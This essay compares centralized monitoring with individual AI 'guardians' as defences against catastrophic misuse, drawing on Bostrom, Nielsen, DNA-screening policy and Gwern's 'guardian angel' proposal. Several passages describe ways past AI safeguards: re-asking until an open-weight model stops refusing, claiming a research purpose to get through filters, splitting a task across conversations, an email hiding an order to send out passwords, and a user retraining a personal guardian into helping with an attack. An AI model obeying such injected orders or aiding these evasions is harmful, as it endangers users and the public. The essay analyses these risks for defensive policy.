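# Individual AI guardians and centralized monitoring as defences against catastrophic misuse

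## Dangerous individuals and the two proposals for stopping them

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable harm. Examples would be a terrorist releasing an engineered virus or a small group setting off a nuclear bomb in a city. Weapons on that scale have so far needed the resources of a state. Some researchers fear that advances in biology, artificial intelligence or a field nobody has thought of yet will put them within reach of individuals. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for such technologies, which would be cheap, easy to follow and immensely destructive.

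In centralized monitoring, a state or company collects many people's data or activity in one place, judges it and decides what to do. An individual guardian is an AI system attached to one person or device, which judges that person's conduct locally and can warn, block or report. Both are forms of preventive policing, which means stopping crimes before they happen instead of punishing them afterwards.

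The threshold for catastrophic harm is a matter of convention. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a low bar for the risks that AI developers must consider: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets a very high one. It defines the "devastation of civilization" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. The case for drastic defences rests on harms towards the upper end of this range, because police forces already deal with people who try to kill fifty others, and do so without monitoring everyone.

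### Why punishment comes too late

Police and courts mostly act after a crime. The police find a burglar, a judge sends him to prison, and the prospect of prison deters some others. Many burglaries still happen, but society survives them.

A society may not survive even one successful attack with a sufficiently destructive weapon. Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies, each of which lets five semi-skilled people make a weapon with a year's work. The first gives them a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and he thinks the great majority of cities might well escape destruction. The second gives them a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release, and he expects civilization to fall within a few years. The outcomes differ because the world can absorb some successful nuclear attacks of this size but not one release of the biological agent.

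Bostrom gives two examples of groups with such aims, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither found an easy way to make them, and whether AI now provides one is disputed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's model o3, which newer models have since overtaken, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A novice would still have to acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and Bengio and colleagues find substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds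 to the danger.

### The apocalyptic residual

Another weakness of deterrence is that it works only on people who mind being caught. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Their motives, he writes, include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He argues that the threat of punishment would be inadequate for such people even if every one of them were certain to be caught.

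Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, or about ten in a city of ten million. He bases this guess on the variety of human character and circumstance, which he takes to mean that someone would choose almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating. Nobody has counted such people, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since hardly any of them have ever had the means to act on their wishes.

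The number also depends on what the act requires. Someone who would press a button in a rage may be unwilling or unable to spend a year in a laboratory. While a weapon is hard to make, the people both willing and able to make and use it may be a handful of trained specialists, whom an employer can screen before hiring. As the weapon gets easier to make, their number grows towards the full 8,000. No list of these people exists, and many will have no criminal record, so a defence that has to stop them must also cover a great many people who would never hurt anyone, as both proposals do.

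### Centralized monitoring and individual guardians

In centralized monitoring, one body watches many people and decides what happens to each. A familiar case is an AI company that scans all the chats on its servers, using a second program to look for signs of misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe providers that use AI in this way to find and block the accounts of known malicious actors, and to detect patterns such as requests for malicious software. A company that finds something alarming can close the account or make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police on its own initiative. Bostrom imagines a much broader version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck that streams video and sound to a central system. When software flags something suspicious in the stream, an officer in a monitoring station watches the feed and can send a drone or a police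 unit.

An individual guardian is comparable to a car that will not start for a drunk driver. The check happens inside the car, covers only the person at the wheel, and need not be reported to anyone else. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, a report to Congress by the US road safety agency, describes two sensors under development, one for breath and one for touch, that would detect when a driver's blood alcohol exceeds the legal limit without the driver having to do anything. MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023), by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, contrasts such passive systems with the ignition interlock, which drivers must blow into.

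Congress ordered the agency in 2021 to require technology of this kind in new cars, and gave it three years to write the rule. According to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*, a trade press account from 2026, the agency missed the deadline and has no timeline for finishing, and no product on the market yet meets the law's standard for passive detection. This is a sobering precedent for AI guardians, which would have a harder task. A car only has to detect blood alcohol, a single quantity with a legal limit, while a guardian against catastrophic misuse would have to judge what a person is trying to do. Guardians also differ in how they act on that judgment, and one that reports to the authorities instead of blocking the action on the spot begins to resemble central monitoring.

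### Four terms for judging a detector

Either system has to pick out a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. How well it does this depends on three numbers, which the car example can illustrate with invented figures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drivers are drunk. The base rate, the share of a population that has the trait sought, is then 2 per cent. The sensors block 18 of the 20 drunk drivers from starting their cars, so their sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that a system flags, is 90 per cent. They also block 49 of the 980 sober drivers, so their false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a system flags, is 5 per cent.

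Of the 67 people the sensors stop, only 18 are drunk. The sensors are fairly accurate, but most of the people they stop are sober because sober drivers are so much more common. Making the sensors stricter raises their sensitivity but also stops more sober drivers, and making them laxer does the reverse. At Bostrom's one in a million, dangerous individuals would be 20,000 times rarer than the drunk drivers in this example.

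The fourth term is "open-weight model". A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they use it. This has advantages. For example, a hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records in the building. But a person banned by a chat company can also download an open-weight model the next day, strip out its safeguards and carry on at home. The maker cannot recall the model, because copies spread.

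How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that on skills used in attacking computer systems, the best open-weight models matched leading closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. One of the open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI warns against extending these results to other fields, including biology. For attacks on computers, at least, any advantage a company gains by monitoring its own users lasts for months.

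### What a working defence has to do

According to Bostrom, whether a state could intercept an attacker depends on how long the attack takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether they look different from behaviour that society wants to permit. Any defence therefore has to reach the dangerous person, recognize the act and intervene in time. It must also keep the harm to innocent people acceptable, a requirement added here because Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance.

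Reach depends partly on coverage. A chat company can monitor only its own customers. The planned American rule would apply only to cars built after it takes effect, so a drunk driver could still start an older car. That gap is tolerable for drunk driving, since few people choose a car because they plan to drive it drunk. But someone planning mass murder has a strong reason to look for a machine that isn't monitored, so a system that covers 95 per cent of the population may cover far less than 95 per cent of the people it is meant to stop.

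A dangerous act is harder to recognize the more it resembles ordinary work. Much of the knowledge that would help somebody make a biological weapon also serves medical research, and researchers testing AI models have got past the models' filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate science. An attacker can also split a task into harmless pieces. In a car-theft example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an old car, and in another which of its wires have to touch for the engine to start. A mechanic might ask either question. Only somebody who sees both conversations, and knows whose car it is, has grounds for suspicion. A central monitor can compare what many people do, while a guardian may have much more information about the one person it deals with.

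How fast a defence must be depends on how long the weapon takes to make. If five people need a year to make it, a human reviewer can take a week over each alarm. Bostrom also imagines a bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the same reviewer would be too slow to stop that. A guardian that blocks an attempt immediately is as fast as a defence can be, but the person can try again on another device unless somebody else learns of the attempt.

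A defence must reach an attacker, recognize the threat and act in time, so the failures at each step compound. If it succeeds nine times in ten at each step, it stops about 73 per cent of attackers. That would be an excellent result against weapons that each kill a few hundred people. Against a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, it would delay the catastrophe somewhat if a second attacker were slow to follow the first.

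These defences burden innocent people, who by Bostrom's own estimate may be as many as 999,999 in every million. The harms include false accusations, lost privacy, lost money and work blocked by a cautious machine. Whoever controls the system might also use it for other purposes. How much of this people should accept depends on what they get in return. Bostrom presumes that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would favour much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Nielsen takes the danger seriously but finds it "not at all clear" that any benefit would justify living under such a regime, though he wonders whether better design could reduce the harm. He traces many disagreements about catastrophic risk to the more basic question of whether recipes for ruin are possible at all. Bostrom leaves that question open, but thinks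 it would be unreasonable to be confident that they are impossible.

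## The argument for monitoring everyone, premise by premise

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white or grey, standing for inventions that are beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that a civilization which keeps drawing will almost certainly come to ruin unless it changes how it governs itself. The case for surveillance concerns black balls that give destructive power to individuals. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

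1. A technology may arrive that lets individuals or small groups destroy cities or more.
2. Some people would use it.
3. Deterrence, secrecy and control of materials would not reliably stop them.
4. Therefore only extremely effective preventive policing would.

Bostrom calls preventive policing "extremely effective" if it lets states make it virtually impossible for anyone to carry out acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Every state would need this ability, because a pathogen from one unmonitored country could kill people in all the others. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to make reluctant states comply.

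To show how secrecy and control of materials could fail, he changes the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A weapon based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep the idea secret without revealing it to them. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. No state could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries within its borders.

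Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He names several, including despotism and conformity, but does not weigh them or give an overall verdict. He told *Cherwell*, Oxford's student newspaper, "This paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but it ran the story under the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor".

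### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a vignette he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone must wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI programs work out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. The state does not need to break anyone's encryption, because the cameras can see what people type and what appears on their screens.

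Suspicious feeds go to monitoring stations, which are vast office complexes staffed day and night. An officer's mildest response is to ask the wearer, through the tag, for an explanation or a better view. A stronger one is to send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested or penalized in another way. To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. The scheme is centralized because the feeds are judged away from the people who wear the tags.

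Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not name the measure of GDP, and his claim was right only at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The world had about 7.7 billion people when he published the paper in 2019, so the bill would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of world output at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). Purchasing power parity suits the wages of local officers better than the price of cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere. Growth and inflation have since brought the share at market rates down to about 1 per cent, provided that $140 still buys the same service.

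The $140 is an example, not a forecast. It comes to 38 cents a day for equipment, data transmission, storage, analysis and staff. Bostrom says the system would plausibly save money at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. But the danger of black balls justifies surveillance only against acts that almost everybody abhors. The savings come from also using it against crimes such as burglary and shoplifting, and that much wider use needs its own justification.

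### Whether such a technology is likely

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world governs itself no better than it does now. History seems to support this, since people have been inventing things for thousands of years and Bostrom knows of no civilization that clearly destroyed itself with its own inventions. One could also argue that if there were a trivially easy way to cause mass destruction, somebody would have found it by now.

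Nielsen thinks this last point is weak, because there are far too many possibilities for random accidents to cover, while someone who understands the science can search where the danger is likely to be. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands of magnesium under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. With enough knowledge of chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that drew its oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread across the sands. The example shows that a society can be close to a catastrophe without suspecting it, though Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

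The barriers that protect people on Earth may also be due to luck. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Nuclear weapons are out of most people's reach because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and nothing guarantees that the next weapon will have a similar bottleneck. The first premise is therefore a serious possibility, but this doesn't show that it is probable, and nobody has a good way to estimate the odds.

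The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts the danger but argues that inventing is not like drawing balls at random from an urn, because each technology builds on others in ways that experts can trace. A good mechanic has a mental map of what each group of parts in a car does and which groups tend to fail, without knowing every part. Researchers could make a similar map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and use it to identify the black-ball technologies in advance and avoid developing them.

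Even a partial map would be useful. Bostrom himself favours discouraging work on laser isotope separation, a cheaper way of enriching uranium. But a complete map would bring back Szilard's problem, because a list of research to avoid would also show people which weapons to look for. Bostrom similarly warns that studying risks can create hazardous information. The map would also work only if everyone permanently avoided the black balls, including states that suspected their rivals of cheating.

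### How many people would use it

Bostrom's guess of one person in a million may be far too high for acts that would destroy civilization. Most terrorists want something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, so governments can bargain with or deter them. Fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and there is no reason to expect them to be especially competent. Means of killing large numbers of people already exist, and very few people use them. Either hardly anyone wants to, or killing on that scale is harder than it looks, or the police are better at stopping it than people think.

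Bostrom answers doubts about motive with an analogy to malicious hackers, who already shut down city services for ransom, or attack out of ideology or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would set off a nuclear weapon, but argues that the exact number of willing attackers matters less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology. It might be one, if the weapon is a sufficiently lethal virus, or hundreds, if each attacker can destroy one city. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that needing between 1 and 10 attackers is as likely as needing between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

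On that assumption, the danger grows with the logarithm of the number of people who would attack. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, or one in a million people, as Bostrom guesses. If half of them no longer wanted to attack, this would prevent a catastrophe only if causing one takes between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. The danger would fall by log 2 divided by log 8,000, or about 8 per cent, which is within the 5 to 10 per cent that Bostrom suggests. If his guess is a hundred times too high and there are only 80 would-be attackers, about half of the danger remains.

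Bostrom uses this reasoning to dismiss attempts to improve people's motives, but it applies equally to policing, since an attacker the police stop does no more harm than someone who never wanted to attack. The table shows this calculation for 8,000 would-be attackers.

| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers who succeed | Share of the danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
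| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

A system that caught nine attackers in ten would be very successful by the standards of ordinary policing, but it would remove only a quarter of the danger. This is why Bostrom insists on extreme reliability, and why a half-effective monitoring system might have most of the drawbacks of a perfect one and few of the benefits.

The result depends on taking seriously the possibility that one person, or a handful, could devastate civilization with some weapon. If devastating civilization required at least a hundred successful attackers with any possible weapon, a world with only 80 attackers would be safe from devastation, though it might lose 80 cities. The number of people with apocalyptic motives therefore matters a good deal to anyone who doubts that a single attacker could ever be enough.

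### Whether surveillance would make things worse

Ćirković adds that people become part of the apocalyptic residual through experience, and he proposes that totalitarianism is one such experience. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humankind, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance slid into tyranny, it could produce more people like her, which would seem to call for still more surveillance.

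A novel is weak evidence for how people become terrorists, though Ćirković also cites scholars who describe a nihilistic strain in totalitarian movements. By the arithmetic above, if surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers and stopped half of them, as many would succeed as before. If it doubled the number but stopped 99 per cent, it would still remove more than 40 per cent of the danger. Radicalization is therefore a serious objection to mediocre surveillance, but it becomes a minor one if the surveillance is excellent. Ćirković accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

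Tyranny is a more serious problem, because it would be a disaster even if it never produced a terrorist. Governments have killed tens of millions of their own people, and a world government with total surveillance would have no foreign rivals to restrain it and little to fear from rebels. It might also seek out the most destructive weapons to stay ahead of any challenger. Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that surveillance could help despots put down rebellion, and that a world government with a pernicious ideology might end political progress. In a footnote he considers rulers with an AI police force who could kill large parts of their own populations without provoking a revolt. Killing on that scale could meet his own definition of devastation.

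Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the system after a black ball appeared, although waiting until then would reduce the risk. Building the panopticon would take many years, while the warning might be only hours or days, for instance if a blogger explained how anybody could turn a newly published result into a weapon. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. But he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that home cameras that the police may switch on only with a warrant could operate lawfully for years and then prove too powerful a tool in the wrong hands.

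Bostrom answers that the alternative may be worse. Building a monitoring system carefully in calm times might prevent a reckless version after the first attack, when a frightened public would accept almost anything, including the imprisonment of many innocent people for each real plotter. That reaction is plausible, but it helps his case only if governments would use the calm to build real safeguards, and he admits that their chances of success need further study. Without an estimate of either risk, we can't tell whether the panopticon would make a catastrophe less likely overall.

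### Guarding materials and machines

The step from the third premise to the conclusion assumes that no narrower measure would be enough. Bostrom regards restricting access to materials as an excellent defence against some threats, but it is useless against others, such as his hypothetical bomb made of glass and metal. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends largely on which kind of threat is coming, and DNA synthesis is the best current test case.

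Biologists can order DNA with a specified sequence from a company, or make it in their own laboratories on a benchtop synthesizer. Screening means checking each order against a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. In 2019, Bostrom recommended going further by having a few closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service, instead of selling synthesizers to anybody.

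American companies screened DNA orders voluntarily for years. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and report suspicious orders. New benchtop synthesizers must not run a job without authorization from an approved screener, except for limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

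Its main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a future administration can revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, are pending. NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to sell in the American market.

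*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays experts' doubts about the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but notes that an attacker could try to get around the length threshold by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. AI biological design tools can also help people evade screening. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible remedy from Google DeepMind, which is still a proof of concept and would watermark AI-generated proteins without impairing their function.

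Even advocates of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, would count as victory by 2030. More than 80 per cent of providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers could still go to the remaining providers if they could identify them, so another goal is to keep attackers uncertain about which providers those are.

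Controlling materials works when a weapon requires something scarce and recognizable that has no substitute. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no private group ever has. DNA screening could stop an amateur who has to order the genes of a known pathogen. It offers much less protection against a trained biologist who can start from a natural organism, and none against a weapon made from household goods or software alone.

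### Building defences

Gronvall also argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the more general idea of speeding up technologies that protect people. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Nielsen sees considerable overlap between d/acc and Bostrom's own principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom's examples of protective work include monitoring disease outbreaks and improving air filters.

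Bostrom grants that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough. How dangerous a black ball is therefore depends on what other technologies exist. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Likewise, a virus may cause a pandemic in one population but die out in another that is already immune.

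If better masks and vaccines made each attack a tenth as deadly, it would take ten times as many successful attacks to devastate civilization. By the logarithmic reasoning above, that would reduce the danger as much as stopping nine attackers in ten. A society that did both would be as safe as one whose police stopped 99 per cent of attackers. On Bostrom's assumptions, several imperfect measures can therefore provide protection that would otherwise require near-perfect surveillance.

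Defences have drawbacks too. An attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to be invented and then reach most of the world in time. Markets also supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Nielsen notes that Buterin wants market incentives to favour protective technology, but finds that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to bring this about. Nielsen's suggestions include new financial instruments and a tax on technologies that harm third parties.

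Defences would be enough against threats that spread slowly or that cheap equipment can block. This includes many pandemics, since clean air and good masks work even against unidentified airborne pathogens. Defences would not be enough against a nuclear explosion, for which Bostrom suspects no adequate protection is possible, or against a pathogen that spreads widely through a population without such equipment before anyone falls ill. The case for universal surveillance is therefore strongest for a weapon that people can make from common materials and that no affordable defence can counter. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

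### What kind of interception

Even for such a weapon, Bostrom's premises establish only that somebody or something must intercept the attacker. He says no state could be allowed to go without continuous surveillance, but adds "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse almost perfectly. He also says the details of the freedom tag are only illustrations. In one variant, the software sends an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least 10 of them vote to investigate. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. He also outlines "structured transparency", in which the system runs only with the permission of several independent parties and each official sees only what the task requires.

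Nielsen goes further and asks whether surveillance could protect liberty as well as today's laws do while still stopping catastrophes. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible. He observes that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition and rarely divide the work among people with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. But he also thinks surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, and he has no worked-out design.

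The new American rules for benchtop synthesizers offer a small example of interception without universal surveillance. The machine blocks a dangerous job on the spot, without anyone monitoring the rest of its owner's life. The process is only partly local, because an outside screener provides the authorization and must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

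## What an individual AI guardian is

Many real systems are neither purely central nor purely individual. Bostrom's freedom tag hangs around one person's neck, but software and officers elsewhere judge what it records. An AI model can run entirely on its owner's laptop and still follow rules that a company rewrites overnight. Six questions describe such systems more precisely than the two labels do:

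1. Where does the system sense? It might use a microphone in a phone, a breath sensor in a car or the text that reaches a company's servers.
2. Where does it judge what it has sensed?
3. Who writes its rules?
4. Who hears of an alarm?
5. What can it do: warn, delay, block or report?
6. Can the person remove it?

Judging is local if the system handles each person's data separately and nobody else can read it, even if the computer is in a data centre. Local judging protects privacy, but whose interests the system serves depends on the answers to the last four questions. Those answers also distinguish four kinds of guardian.

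### Four kinds of guardian

A loyal assistant follows its user's values and raises alarms only with the user. The user can switch it off at any time. It protects the user from other people, for example by spotting a fraudulent email, and from mistakes the user would regret.

A commitment device is a restriction that a person places on their own future behaviour. They choose the rule in a calm moment, and the device later enforces it by delaying or blocking something they have come to want, or by alerting a friend they have picked. They can eventually remove the device, but it works better if removing it takes time or effort.

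A chaperone accompanies a user through a task, and the user cannot take risky steps without its approval. Someone other than the user writes its rules. The user can escape the chaperone only by giving up the tool it guards. The chaperone does not have to tell anyone what it has blocked.

An informant reports to an authority that the user did not choose. It may have no other function, and the user may not know it exists.

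One machine can combine these roles. Under the new American rules, for example, benchtop DNA synthesizers will be chaperones, and the outside screeners who report to the FBI will add the role of informant.

*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a "guardian angel" that falls between the loyal assistant and the commitment device. It would run on top of a person's email, chats, documents and phone, and keep the data on the device where possible. It would look for common mistakes, such as creating a legal risk or breaching privacy, and for signs that the user is tired or in a hurry. Depending on how serious the problem is, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. The user could also let it alert a trusted person. One suggested first version is a plugin that detects an angry email and proposes sending it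 after a cooling-off period.

Forethought wants such tools to help people make decisions they will still endorse later, but notes that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. It calls closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels", and regards them as a corrupted form of its idea. A defence against catastrophic misuse has to constrain some people, so it would need a tool of that kind.

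Of the four kinds, only the chaperone and the informant restrain a person who is determined to do harm. A chaperone does so directly, if the attack requires the tool it guards. An informant relies on the police to stop the attack in time, but its warning still helps if the attacker moves to another device. A commitment device can restrain someone who fears their own rages and sets it up in advance, but not someone who never wanted to be stopped. A loyal assistant only stops its user from doing things the user does not really want to do.

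### Gwern's loyal assistant

The most detailed design for a loyal assistant is in *Guardian Angels*, where the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes giving each person an AI model that imitates their personality, values and preferences. He wants it to make people far more productive and protect them from manipulation. His great-aunt received so many scam calls that she let her daughter screen all her calls, and he doubts he will cope any better once AI is writing the scams.

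A chatbot company usually trains one model to have one helpful personality, fixes its weights and serves it to everybody. Gwern would instead start from a model whose training had kept it as varied as possible, then train it on everything available about one person, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions. The model predicts the next piece of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the person's actual words more likely. A model that does this well can write as the person would and judge a plan by what the person would think of it.

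Training continues while the user works with the model, a technique called dynamic evaluation. If the user corrects a mistake, the correction changes the weights, so the model should not repeat the mistake the next day. Mixing in some older, general text keeps the model from losing its other skills, and Gwern estimates that this might add as little as 5 per cent to the computation required.

The model also asks the user about decisions on which several versions of it disagree, and trains on the answers. Gwern expects many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

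Learning from a piece of text takes about twice as much computation as reading it, so continuous training at least triples the cost of running the model. Gwern advises designers to plan for more than $1,000 a month per user at mid-2026 prices. He expects most guardians to run on tamper-proof servers that users reach over encrypted connections, because few people want to maintain a powerful computer at home. In the summer of 2026 he was working on a first prototype, which would learn from about a gigabyte of his writing and chat logs.

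This design might also resist some attacks that fool ordinary chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot may obey an instruction hidden in an email, such as an order to send the user's passwords to a Russian address, because the instruction might be legitimate for some user. A model that works for only one person, who has no reason to send passwords there, should treat the instruction as text to read and not as an order.

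None of this would restrain a user who wanted to kill people. The training treats any departure from what the user would do as an error. If a guardian refused to help a terrorist with an attack, the terrorist would correct it, and the correction would become training data. If it asked whether he meant what he wrote, he would say yes. Either way, the guardian would become more willing to help.

Gwern's principles rule out a built-in exception. The guardian must not "manipulate or control or guide" its user in any way that does not derive from the user, and he writes that the user's ethics "are not the GA-developer's problem", where GA stands for guardian angel. In the *Guardian Angels* thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader asked whether a model could imitate a successful scammer. Another replied that this seemed central to the proposition, and that the guardian should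 amplify a scammer's scamming as it would a thinker's thinking.

A guardian like this could make a dangerous person more dangerous. Gwern aims to become a hundred times more productive as a writer. If attackers gained even a small part of that increase in planning or technical work, more of the people willing to cause mass death would be able to do so.

A hopeful reply is that few people want only one thing. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest that a model trained on a person's writing could act as a moral adviser, pointing out shifts in their values and helping them reflect on who they want to be. Someone drawn to violence may also have written about their doubts, and reminding them of those doubts might help if they are wavering. But a user who has made up their mind can train the model not to raise them.

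Imitation is also less accurate than the term "digital twin" implies. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, question whether an AI can be someone's twin, as companies and some researchers claim. Toubia (2025) found that AI twins captured some differences between people but not individuals' unique judgments. The twins were less accurate on political questions than on social or personality questions, and more accurate for people with moderate political views. If Gwern's guardians had the same weakness, they would imitate extremists especially badly. A poor copy of a terrorist might keep some scruples from its original training, but only by accident, and better training would remove them.

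Loyal assistants could reduce catastrophic risk by protecting potential victims. Gwern describes them as one layer of a society-wide defence, in which each person's guardian screens messages for fraud and propaganda. This screening would make some attacks on computer systems harder, since many begin with a deceptive message, but it would not protect people from a biological virus released in an airport.

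### The debate on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, discussed the proposal at length under the title *Guardian Angels* (2026). Some were enthusiastic. One said that models imitating him or other people had given him his best help with thinking, and he considered guardians of this kind among the most promising uses of AI.

Another commenter asked which of a person's desires the guardian should follow, for example whether it should find better odds for a woman addicted to online sports betting or help her stop. A guardian that finds better odds is a loyal assistant to the person she is today. One that helps her stop is a commitment device if she asked for this in advance, and a chaperone if a company decided it for her. A different commenter imagined a guardian that blocks the user's internet after eight in the evening because it predicts that the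 user would have done so anyway. This would work like a commitment device, except that the user never made the commitment.

One reply listed ways to settle such conflicts. Users could customize their guardians or refine them gradually, and communities could share advice. Companies could also build "strong redlines" into the guardians they sell, which would spare users the choice. Redlines would partly solve the problem of malicious users, but they would make the guardian a chaperone wherever they applied. They would also violate Gwern's principle that all guidance must come from the user.

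Several commenters doubted that an imitation would be loyal. Gwern considers it an ally of its user by definition, because it shares the user's values. One critic replied that some values refer to oneself, so a copy of somebody who wants to be rich and admired might want those things for itself and treat the original as a rival. The same critic objected to Gwern's claim that the guardian would produce what its user would, only better. In this critic's view, making an imitation smarter without corrupting its values is nearly the whole problem of AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

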